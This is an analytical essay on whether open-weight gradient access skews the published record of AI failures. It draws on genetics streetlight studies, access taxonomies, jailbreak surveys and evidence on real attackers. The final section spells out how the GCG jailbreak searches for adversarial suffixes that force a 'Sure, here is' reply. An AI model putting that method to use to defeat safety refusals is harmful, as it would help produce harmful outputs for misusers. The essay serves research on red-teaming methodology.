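# Does gradient access bias which AI vulnerabilities are found and published?

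## What is a streetlight effect, and how would one show it here?

AI models fail in ways their developers did not intend. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Rewording a harmful request can be enough. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, such as an email from a stranger, that diverts the model from its user's task. Researchers inside and outside AI companies look for such failures, publish many of the ones they find, and build defences against the ones they have read about.

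How researchers can search for an AI model's failures depends on the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has released the trained parameters, or weights. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its developer's app or programming interface. A researcher who has the weights can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to make a failure more likely, and can use a program to automate the search. Everyone else writes inputs and reads the outputs. Most researchers can use gradient search only on open-weight models, where it is convenient, so the published record of AI failures may lean towards those that gradients are good at finding, which would be a streetlight effect.

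### The drunkard's search

The term comes from a joke about a drunk man who searches for his key under a street lamp, some distance from where he dropped it, because the light is better there. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a posting to a linguists' mailing list, traced the story to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, in which a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue gropes for it in Copley Square. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the story in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on the methodology of the behavioural sciences, to complain that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in those sciences.

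A streetlight effect occurs when people search where it is easiest to look and then treat what they find as a fair sample of what exists. A man who has lost his key at night can reasonably search under a streetlight, because the key might be there and he might find nothing in the dark. His mistake would be to conclude from that search that he knows what is lying in the rest of the street.

In genetics, about 5% of human protein-coding genes account for half of the publications, according to *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model, a laboratory game and forty years of gene research to examine whether that kind of crowding leads to fewer discoveries.

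With one of the paper's sets of values, the model has five people each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2. Everyone who picks a project gets its full value, and after the first round everyone sees what the chosen projects were worth. With no information at the start, the five people choose different projects. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and each person can expect about 14.6 in total over the two rounds.

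Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 6. A player who takes it twice gets 12. A player who explores alone expects 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second (a one-in-five chance of 15, otherwise a return to the 6), for a total of 11.4. So everyone takes the 6 twice, and nobody finds the 15. The accurate information has left the group worse off, even though each player chose sensibly.

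People behaved similarly in a laboratory experiment. In groups of five, 180 participants played 720 rounds of a game, looking for gems behind five mountains. Each mountain hid a cheap topaz with 60% probability, a ruby with 20% and a diamond with 20%. When the experimenters revealed a ruby before play began, groups were 56% less likely to find a diamond than groups that started with no information, yet they earned only about 5% less, a loss they would hardly have noticed. Revealing a topaz did no measurable harm, and the effect disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain.

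In the gene data, the counterpart of the ruby is a gene with a moderately strong link to a disease. By 1982, researchers had found such a gene for Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and they pursued it. They did not identify the gene that causes the disease until 1999. Across many diseases, Hoelzemann and colleagues report that moderately strong early leads reduced the chance of a later breakthrough by 16 percentage points compared with weak ones. The direction of that result is more certain than its size, because one of the paper's regressions gives 11 points, and the text puts the sample at 3,864 diseases in one place and 5,519 in another.

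All of this concerns people drawn to a known, decent reward. The same could happen in AI research if one family of attacks works so well that every team does better by publishing a variant of it. Gradient access, however, is more about how easy vulnerabilities are to study, and the paper's closest evidence on that comes from mouse genetics. Scientists can study a human gene more cheaply when laboratory mice carry a version of it. Such genes appeared in publications 2.6 years earlier than others and were about 27% more likely to have been studied before 2000. Open-weight models are similar stand-ins, since researchers can examine their internals.

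### What a researcher can reach

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, which stay fixed after training. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with every prompt. To get a gradient, a researcher first chooses a loss, a number that is low when the model produces the output she wants. The gradient describes how fast and in which direction the loss changes when the inputs or weights change slightly.

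Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer "banana" when asked for the capital of France. She could add some words to the question, look at the answer, and try again with other words. If she has access to the gradient, she can estimate in one calculation which changes to the added words would make "banana" more likely.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish levels of access by what an investigator can see. With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output token probabilities. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients. Outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers training data, documentation, source code, the developer's own test results, and help from its staff. The table is a condensed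 version of theirs.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks written by hand | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Automated attacks that use no gradients | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks built on another model and carried over | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | no | yes | yes | no |
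| Gradient attacks, and hybrids that include them | no | no | yes | no |
| Attacks on the activations themselves | no | no | yes | no |
| Study of the model's internal mechanisms | no | no | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | no | no | yes | no |
| Review of training data, methods and source code | no | no | no | yes |

Every "yes" in the black-box column is also a "yes" in the white-box column, because someone who holds the weights can still write prompts by hand, run a test set, or talk to the model and see what it does. The row on attacks carried over from another model includes text that a researcher finds by gradient search on an open-weight model and then sends to a closed one. Casper and colleagues count that as a black-box technique because the closed model's developer has revealed nothing. So a recorded failure of a closed model may still have been found using gradients.

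In principle, an outsider can also have gradient access without open weights. A developer can run white-box procedures on the outsider's behalf while keeping the weights on its own servers, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. This allows everything in the white-box column, but the outsider cannot copy the parameters. In practice, few outsiders get anything like it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access to the leading companies' models as "highly limited", and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict even the outside evaluators they invite to sending queries and reading the answers. Open weights come without the training data and code unless the developer releases those as well, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management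 Framework* (2026) notes in its discussion of reproducibility.

Studies define these access terms differently. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, while the table above classifies it as white-box and *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator is a company that has the logs and system prompts of a product it runs on someone else's model but cannot see the model's internals. A claim that "grey-box testing" found or missed something therefore means little unless the reader knows which signals the testers had.

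### Four biases under one name

The complaint that researchers look where it is easiest to look can mean at least four things. They have different remedies, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One form of streetlight effect is a bias in the choice of models to study. Open-weight models are easier to study, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced of them only several months behind the leading closed models. But they differ from closed products in a way that affects which failures researchers see. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off external safeguards such as content filters, and a researcher who tests the model without them will not learn how the filters around a closed product fail.

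A bias in search method is separate from a bias in which models are studied. It concerns whether researchers use gradients, write prompts, or watch the model behave across many ordinary situations. Open weights permit gradient work but don't require it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), for example, studies an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. This requires control over how the model runs, which everyone who downloads it has, but no gradients. A count of papers on open-weight models is therefore a poor measure of how much research depends on gradients. A field that studied only open-weight models, and only by conversation, would be completely biased in its choice of models without being at all biased toward gradient methods.

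The goal of the search can also bias what researchers find. A gradient needs a loss, which is a number that someone can compute. It is easy to compute one for whether a reply begins with the word "banana", but hard or impossible for whether a model gradually stops telling the user when he is wrong over forty messages. Researchers who rely on gradients may therefore drift towards failures of the first kind even when they have full access to a model, and giving them more weights would not change that.

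Publication, the last stage, can skew the record even when the search was even-handed. In genetics, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) found that genome-wide experiments cover little-known genes, but that some of these genes are dropped when the results are reported. The equivalent in AI would be a company that finds a failure in its own closed model, fixes it and tells nobody, or a reviewer who prefers an attack with a precise success rate over a careful description of odd behaviour.

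### A simple model of the published record

The four biases fit into one line of arithmetic. For any class of failure:

expected published failures = number that exist × chance of detection with the access used × chance of publication

The choice of model, method and goal affects how likely a vulnerability is to be found. Editors, company lawyers and researchers' own tastes then influence how likely it is to be published.

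In an invented example, there are 100 failures of class A, such as gibberish strings that derail a model, and 100 of class B, such as bad habits that emerge only in long conversations. Researchers detect 60% of class A and 10% of class B, and publish one paper on each failure they detect. The literature then holds 60 papers on A and 10 on B. A reader who takes it for a fair sample will conclude that gibberish strings are six times as common as bad habits, when the two are equally common. If researchers publish only half of the failures they detect of each class, the counts fall to 30 and 5, but the ratio is still six to one and the reader is just as misled.

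Running the formula backwards from the number of papers is harder. Sixty papers could come from 100 failures with a 60% chance of detection, or from 600 failures with a 10% chance. So a lopsided literature cannot by itself show a bias, because class A might really be bigger. To tell, one needs outside information about at least one of the hidden quantities, such as an estimate of how many failures remain undiscovered, or a change in one of them while the others stay constant.

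The easiest change to picture is one of method. The invented figures can stand for the yield of gradient search, with a second team that works only by prompting and detects 20% of class A and 50% of class B. If the two searches succeed or fail independently, together they detect 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 68% of class A and 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55% of class B. The literature goes from 60 class A failures and 10 class B failures to 68 and 55. Real searches are unlikely to be independent, because a failure that is easy for one team to find is often easy for the other, and the combined totals would then be lower. But a strong bias of method should produce a shift of that size in the mix when the models stay the same.

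### What would count as evidence

The most direct test is to run gradient search and prompting on the same target and compare the failures they find. If each finds classes of failure that the other misses, and the literature mostly covers the gradient classes, the case for a bias of method is good. The case fails if both find largely the same failures, however many gradient papers there are. Casper and colleagues expect differences. In their survey of attacks on language models, gradient methods are best at producing prompts that look like nonsense to a human reader, while many black-box methods produce readable text. However, a difference in how attacks look is weaker evidence than a difference in the failures they cause, since a nonsense string and a readable story may get round the same refusal.

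Raw comparisons between open and closed models deserve more suspicion, because they can suggest a streetlight effect where there is none. *Streetlight effect in PubPeer comments* (Maddi, Guaspare-Cartron and colleagues, 2024) examined 51,882 publications that had drawn comments on PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published papers. Open-access journals were 33% more prevalent there than in the scientific literature as a whole, because PubPeer's users comment mostly on medicine and biology, where open access is common. Within the same discipline, open-access publications were 16% less prevalent on the site than in the literature at large, so the raw difference was not evidence that critics favor papers they can read for free.

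Published failures could cluster on open-weight models for reasons other than gradient access. Academic groups may be more interested in the kind of failure that occurs in those models, or may use them because they are free and don't change from month to month. A fair comparison would have to hold the type of failure and the type of research group fixed.

Subjects that are easy to study may also really differ from those that are hard to study. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* found that neglected genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues. This makes them harder to investigate by standard methods, so their neglect is partly due to the genes themselves. Some failures of AI models may likewise be rare or hard to reproduce, whatever access researchers have.

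A case in which only access changed would be better evidence than any comparison at a single point in time. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied such a case, in which genetically engineered research mice became more openly available to scientists. It compared the change in research on the affected mice with the change over the same years in research that the new openness did not affect, a method known as difference-in-differences. Openness brought in new researchers and a wider range of research paths. AI developers create similar changes in access whenever they release the weights of a previously closed model or stop showing output probabilities through an interface. A later shift in the mix of failures reported for that model, relative to models whose access stayed the same, would show that access steers what people find, while no shift would mean the explanation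 lies elsewhere.

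## How much vulnerability research depends on open weights, and why?

Gradient access can skew the record of AI failures only if researchers rely on it heavily. Counts of studies and methods partly support that premise. Open-weight models appear in most recent studies that compare language models, but most published jailbreak methods need no gradients.

### A habit from image recognition

Gradient attacks predate chatbots. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. For example, a researcher who has the weights of a program that recognises objects in photographs can compute how each pixel affects the program's confidence that a picture shows a banana. The researcher can then adjust thousands of pixels very slightly until the program labels the picture "toaster", even though it looks the same to a person.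 Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

The problem appealed to researchers partly because a photograph has one correct label, so it is clear whether an attack worked, and because pixels can change by tiny amounts, so gradients guide the search well. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov et al., 2020) describes how this work led to a "standard" threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Most researchers called a network robust if it still labelled a certain percentage of altered test inputs correctly.

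Researchers raised objections early. In an unpublished 2018 paper, mostly about computer vision, Gilmer and colleagues tried to work out what adversarial examples meant for real-world security. Two years later, Evtimov and colleagues still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems or to models in other fields. They also pointed out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

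*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best source on what the field was doing by then. It surveyed the proceedings of four leading computer-security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 proposed attacks on machine-learning models or defences against them, and 78 of those 88 considered only deep learning (neural networks). Some other kinds of model, such as decision trees, have no gradients to compute. Images were the test material in 63% of the papers, while only 5% looked at malware, phishing or network intrusion.

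In about four in five of the papers, the researchers attacked a model they had built themselves. Anyone who trains a model can compute its gradients, so most of the researchers had white-box access to their target, whatever access they assumed an attacker would have.

Apruzzese and colleagues recorded what the attacker in each of 88 papers knew about the model's parameters, but their table can't be used to count how many papers assumed an attacker with gradients. Where a paper tried several attackers, the table lists only the weakest, so a paper that ran both a white-box and a black-box attack is listed as black-box. Papers also use these terms inconsistently, and the "gray-box" attacker in one knew about as much as the "white-box" attacker in another. The team declines to draw any trend from the entries because every paper sets up a different scenario. They do observe more generally that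 most defence papers assume by default an attacker who knows everything, while attack papers commonly give the attacker limited knowledge or a limited number of queries.

The field then moved on to language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field had not solved its earlier problems and that the new ones are less clearly defined.

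Gradients are also less well suited to text than to images, because a pixel can be made 1% brighter but a token can only be replaced with another token. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens. Researchers still adapted gradient search to text. The best-known result is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023, which uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap in a string added to the user's request. Many later methods are variants of it.

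### Which models, and which methods

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) is the largest count of the models that researchers use. Dunivin used software to find the names of language models in 21 million full-text scientific articles and judge whether each article used a model or only mentioned it. The software identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used at least one. Among the 29,000 papers from the first half of 2026 that used two or more model families, 87.2% used an open-weight family and 64.6% used OpenAI's GPT.

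These papers come from all of science, and an unknown share of them are safety research. Many use a language model only as a tool, for tasks such as classifying documents. Dunivin treats papers with several model families as a crude proxy for research on AI itself, which is about as close as this dataset comes to identifying safety research.

The gap between 87.2% and 64.6% also makes the preference for open weights look bigger than it is. The 87.2% counts papers that used any of a long list of families, while the 64.6% counts papers that used one particular family. Papers in this group used three or four families on average, so each had several chances to include an open-weight one. Open-weight families accounted for 59.3% of all uses of a model family in these papers. Among papers whose authors chose only one family, 44.0% used an open-weight family and 44.2% used GPT.

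The figures also don't show that researchers wanted gradients. Much of the recent growth comes from Chinese models, especially Qwen, and from researchers in China. In 2026, after statistical adjustment, 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Price, language and local availability could explain that difference even if the researchers had no interest in the models' internals.

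Surveys of jailbreak methods come closer to answering the question because they label each method by the access it requires. The figures below add up the entries in the tables of three recent surveys, using the surveys' own labels: Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*; Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security); and Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents as well as on chatbots. A surrogate model is an accessible model that an attacker uses to build an attack meant for a different model.

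| Survey | Entries counted | Black-box | Black-box with a surrogate | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 36 | 23 (64%) | no separate label | 13 (36%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 34 | 25 (74%) | 3 (9%) | 6 (18%) |
| Mia and colleagues | 86 of 116 | just over 70% | no separate label | just under 30% |

Some entries in Wu and colleagues' table cover two papers. Counting papers instead of entries gives 27 black-box and 16 white-box, nearly the same split.

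Black-box methods outnumber white-box ones by about two to one in one survey and by more in the others, but the labels are rough. Some methods labeled white-box use no gradients, such as BEAST, which Mia and colleagues describe as a gradient-free search. Some labeled black-box could not work without open weights. TriageFuzz, for example, is labeled black-box in the same survey but needs a surrogate model whose internals the attacker can read. Mia and colleagues also searched the literature for terms such as tool use and memory poisoning. Attacks of those kinds mostly work by sending text to an agent, so including them would raise the black-box share.

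The six white-box methods in Xu and colleagues' table all date from 2023 or 2024, and none of the eight methods from 2025 is white-box. This is weak evidence that researchers have lost interest in gradients, because eight methods is a small sample, the table is a selection of representative methods, and Mia and colleagues list several later white-box attacks.

Wu and colleagues' table also lists the models each method was tried on. All 13 white-box entries used only open-weight models, as expected. Of the 23 black-box entries, one used only open-weight models and 15 used both open-weight and closed models. Overall, 29 of the 36 entries (81%) include an open-weight model and 22 (61%) include a closed one. Wu and colleagues thought researchers had tested closed models such as GPT-4 widely but had paid too little attention to newer open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. A streetlight effect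 would instead predict too little testing of closed models.

The jailbreak literature does not lean towards gradients in its number of methods. It could still lean towards them in which attacks developers test their defences against, since a survey gives GCG one row whether three later papers use it or three hundred. The lean could also lie outside jailbreaks. All three surveys start from attacks that try to break a safety rule, so they don't measure how much effort went into looking for failures that involve no attacker.

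### Why researchers choose open weights

Cost is the obvious reason researchers depend on open weights. Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences on open-weight models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a single server with two graphics cards. They paid no per-query fees to run these models and needed nobody's permission, although they used a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, to grade answers.

But cost does much more to explain why researchers download models than why they compute gradients on them. Xu and colleagues observe that attacks that rewrite a whole prompt need fewer queries and less computing per attempt than attacks that search token by token. Among the older papers, Apruzzese and colleagues found two that reported the price of their attacks on commercial services, which was a few dollars.

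Closed models also change. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to say whether a number was prime. Performance shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 comparison because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model. Changes to closed models also make jailbreak results hard to interpret. If an attack worked in March and fails in June, the developer may have fixed the weakness, changed something unrelated, or moved users to a different model under the same name.

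Open weights also make it easier for researchers to know what they are testing. A closed product may combine the language model with a hidden system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), input and output filters, web search and a record of the user's earlier chats. When such a product refuses a request, an outsider cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. With an open-weight model, a researcher can run the model alone, then add a filter and see what changes.

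Permission also affects which models researchers attack. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that so many of the 88 papers attacked home-made models because researchers struggle to get permission to test commercial ones. None of the papers attacked a system that works out of its users' sight, such as a company's internal intrusion detector. Companies usually protect such systems with confidentiality agreements. Researchers who send a public chatbot thousands of harmful requests also risk losing their accounts, which cannot happen with a downloaded model. It is hard to say how many researchers this deters.

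Reviewing policy also slightly encourages research on open-weight models. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main computational-linguistics conferences, advises reviewers not to ask authors for comparisons with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed models.

None of these reasons is specific to gradients, and those that are have more to do with scores. Xu and colleagues argue that methods that read a model's internal signals thrive because those signals show, after every step, whether the search is improving. A gradient attack also produces an attack success rate, which the next paper can beat. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) blames much of the last decade's lack of progress on a narrow focus on improving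 such numbers. Papers also reuse benchmarks. Of the 88 papers from 2019 to 2021, 80% ran their experiments on standard ones.

Xu and colleagues warn that attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and call for different defences. For example, two attacks might each succeed on 60 of 100 test requests, one by surrounding the request with nonsense text and the other by pressing the model repeatedly over a long conversation. A researcher who wants a publishable result can raise the first attack's score from 60 to 65 by refining the nonsense text. That improvement resembles the known ruby in Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment, a safe reward that draws people away from exploring.

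Researchers also face a pull toward proprietary models, and it seems to be strong. Schwinn and colleagues complain that work on language models prizes record-breaking attacks on proprietary models over reproducible work on open ones, and they would like academics to use open-weight models more. This is an informed challenge to the view that the field already spends too much time on open models because they are easier to study.

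### The strongest-attacker argument

Researchers who attack models with gradients usually argue that a defence should hold against the strongest attacker, whether or not criminals use gradients too. This argument goes back to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, since that knowledge may leak.

Schwinn and colleagues put the idea in mathematical form. The worst that an attacker can do to a model f on an input x is

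δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), taken over all x̃ in C(x)

Here C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, such as all versions of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than 2%, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. For most practical models, nobody can compute δ* exactly. A successful attack gives a lower bound on δ*, because it shows that at least that much damage is possible, and a mathematical certificate of robustness gives an upper bound.

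Suppose an attack could reduce the fruit recogniser's confidence in "banana" by at most 40 percentage points. A weak attack reduces it by 10 points, and a strong one by 35. Both results are valid lower bounds on the worst case, but a developer who has seen only the first will think the program is far safer than it is. White-box access includes everything an outsider can do, so it can only bring the lower bound closer to the truth.

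Research on image recognition supports this. Researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and later evaluations broke most of them, often with attack methods that already existed when the defence was published. Many of these defences had worked by making the model's weak points harder to find, and they failed under more careful testing.

The argument is stronger for open-weight models because companies and individuals use them. If a business builds its customer-service assistant on an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model, so white-box access is a realistic assumption. Apruzzese and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the field, accept that attackers can easily acquire full knowledge of systems whose code is public, such as the driving software OpenPilot.

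Replication is another part of the defence of using open weights. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed model is enough to prove that something can happen at all. They consider it adequate only in principle for measuring how well or how often a model does something, or for comparing two models, because its developer would have to guarantee fixed versions and disclose more than any developer does now. They consider it no use for studying internal mechanisms. So a researcher can legitimately report a new kind of failure in a closed product from one well-documented conversation, but she needs open weights to get a dependable success rate, which is what researchers like to compare.

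Gradient search might also stand in for cruder methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of attacks on a malware detector in commercial use, argues along these lines in reply to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. It assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy as GCG, trying small edits at random and keeping the best. A gradient search would then find in hours roughly what a patient attacker finds by trial and error. This is reasonable for attackers who make the same sort of edits, but we can learn little from it about those who do something else entirely.

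Gradient attacks may not be the strongest attacks on language models, which is a problem for the strongest-attacker argument. Schwinn and colleagues themselves point out that white-box attacks on image classifiers could completely break any undefended model, whatever its size. Automated attacks on language models typically fell well short of 100% success, even against undefended models, and human jailbreakers still outperformed them. One team came close to 100% by combining human-designed prompts with automated search. If gradient attacks give only a loose lower bound on a model's vulnerability, then surviving them doesn't show how well a defence would withstand stronger attacks.

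The principle is therefore a good reason to give testers the weights, but not to limit them to gradients, since the strongest attacker would also write prompts, hold long conversations and try whatever else might work. Researchers often use the principle to support more than this.

### What attackers do

Critics of the practice reply that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that this rarely involves gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

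They then studied a security company's commercial product that uses image-recognition models to spot phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the product scanned hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most popular targets, and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these by eye until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then studied how each had confused the detector. The most common tricks were altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out the name or the logo. None of these tricks requires mathematics, and phishers have used several of them for decades.

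This is good evidence that simple methods work on a real detector. It is weaker evidence that attackers never use gradients, because the researchers examined only pages that the company's detector had classified with low confidence. The detector would misclassify a highly successful adversarial example with high confidence, so the sample would exclude it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell for certain how an attacker made a given page. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in February 2023, they asked on one of their last slides whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

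Their other main case is a contest that technology companies ran in 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could query the detectors without limit and saw a probability each time, which is a form of grey-box access. Four teams succeeded on all 70 combinations of page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the team with the fewest queries won.

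The winning pair had planned to query the detectors heavily, build copies of them and attack the copies. They dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred queries, and relied on their knowledge of web code instead. They finished on day 42, the last day, while the third-place contestant, working alone, had finished by day 12. The winners look most efficient by query count but much less so by human effort. A scoring rule also changed the method that capable attackers used, which is more relevant to a streetlight effect. If the organisers had scored the contest differently, its records might suggest that real attackers copy models.

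Even a perfect attack on a model may achieve little if the model is only part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first looks for automated behaviour and blocks anyone who sends many queries in a short time. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, the third looks for suspicious patterns of activity, and the fourth examines the content of posts. The image and text classifiers that researchers like to attack are used mostly in the fourth layer. A spammer who gets caught usually doesn't learn which layer caught them.

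The same objection appears in research on systems that detect intruders in computer networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks as powerful for research but impractical for real attackers. Outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it. The features it measures also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them one at a time like pixels in an image.

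Practitioners seem to agree with the critics, judging by surveys that Apruzzese and colleagues collected. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants didn't know how to respond to attacks on their models and worried mainly about tampering with training data. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures to such attacks, and the general reaction was "Why do so?" The head of AI at the security firm Sophos shared this skepticism, arguing that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale pattern, and that criminals already have plenty of other ways to get past detectors.

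Practitioners know better than most researchers what problems they encounter, so their lack of concern shows that gradient attacks are not causing them obvious trouble, but someone could still use one. Another of the surveys found that most developers lacked the understanding to secure their systems, and such developers might well miss a sophisticated attack. A 2021 study of mobile apps found that 41% of those with machine learning did nothing to protect their models, so an attacker could presumably copy one and compute its gradients.

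Nearly all of this evidence concerns detectors of spam, phishing and malware. Someone attacking a chatbot needs gradients even less. A phisher learns late, if ever, whether a detector caught his page, while a chatbot answers every attempt in plain language within seconds and often explains why it refused. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own generative AI products to find weaknesses, also concluded that attackers don't need gradients to break these products.

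## How does a gradient attack work, and what can it not look for?

A gradient attack changes an input step by step to reduce a loss. The changes the researcher permits and the quantity the loss measures determine what the attack can find. In the usual attack on a language model, the researcher adds a short string of tokens to a single message and measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a particular phrase. Many failures of AI models involve neither a short string nor an opening phrase.

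### Pixels and tokens

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier. Take a very simple classifier that multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "banana". An attacker raises each value by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score moves by

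ε × m × n

A change of ε to each pixel is too small to notice, regardless of the number of pixels, but the total effect on the score grows with n. Suppose a colour picture has 120,000 values, the weights all have size 0.01, and ε is 0.007. The attack then moves the score by 8.4. If the attacker chose the directions at random instead, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.02.

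In a real network, the gradient gives these directions. Goodfellow and colleagues found that deep networks behave enough like the simple classifier for the method to work on them too. They used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave to a photograph.

Tokens are discrete, so an attack can't raise one by 0.007. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a gradient exists, but the improved numbers usually don't match any real token. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how much this matters. They used brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2, an early language model, output an unlikely token. For example, the token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", but an open bracket earlier in the text can make it a closing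 bracket. Brute force had already shown that a working string existed in each test case, so any attack that failed to find one was too weak.

Two existing attacks solved 11.1% and 3.1% of these problems. With ten times as many tokens to change, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The same team then attacked models that accept both images and text. They altered the pixels of the images and got abusive output every time. So in mid-2023, the failure of a gradient attack on a language model's text input was very weak evidence that the model was robust.

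### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better attack on text would succeed. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. GCG adds a string, called a suffix, after the user's request to make the model begin its reply with a target string, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The team reasoned that a model that has started by agreeing will usually go on to comply.

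The target includes a restatement of the request because, if it were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

Write x for the whole input, including the suffix, and t₁, t₂, …, t_T for the tokens of the target. The loss is

loss(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_T | x, t₁, …, t_T₋₁)]

Each term in the loss uses the probability of the next target token, given the earlier ones. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a very unlikely token adds a lot. *Claudini* (2026), which tests more than thirty attacks derived from GCG and has AI agents design new ones, calls this the token-forcing loss.

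GCG starts from a meaningless suffix, such as 20 exclamation marks, and repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the gradient at every position in the suffix. This gives an estimate, for each token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, make each one separately, and run the model to get the true loss.
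4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and go back to the beginning.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows a million single-token swaps. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, and the attack tests 512 of them on the model at each step. The published budget is 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites this budget when it criticizes attacks of this type as slow, resource-intensive and hard to tune.

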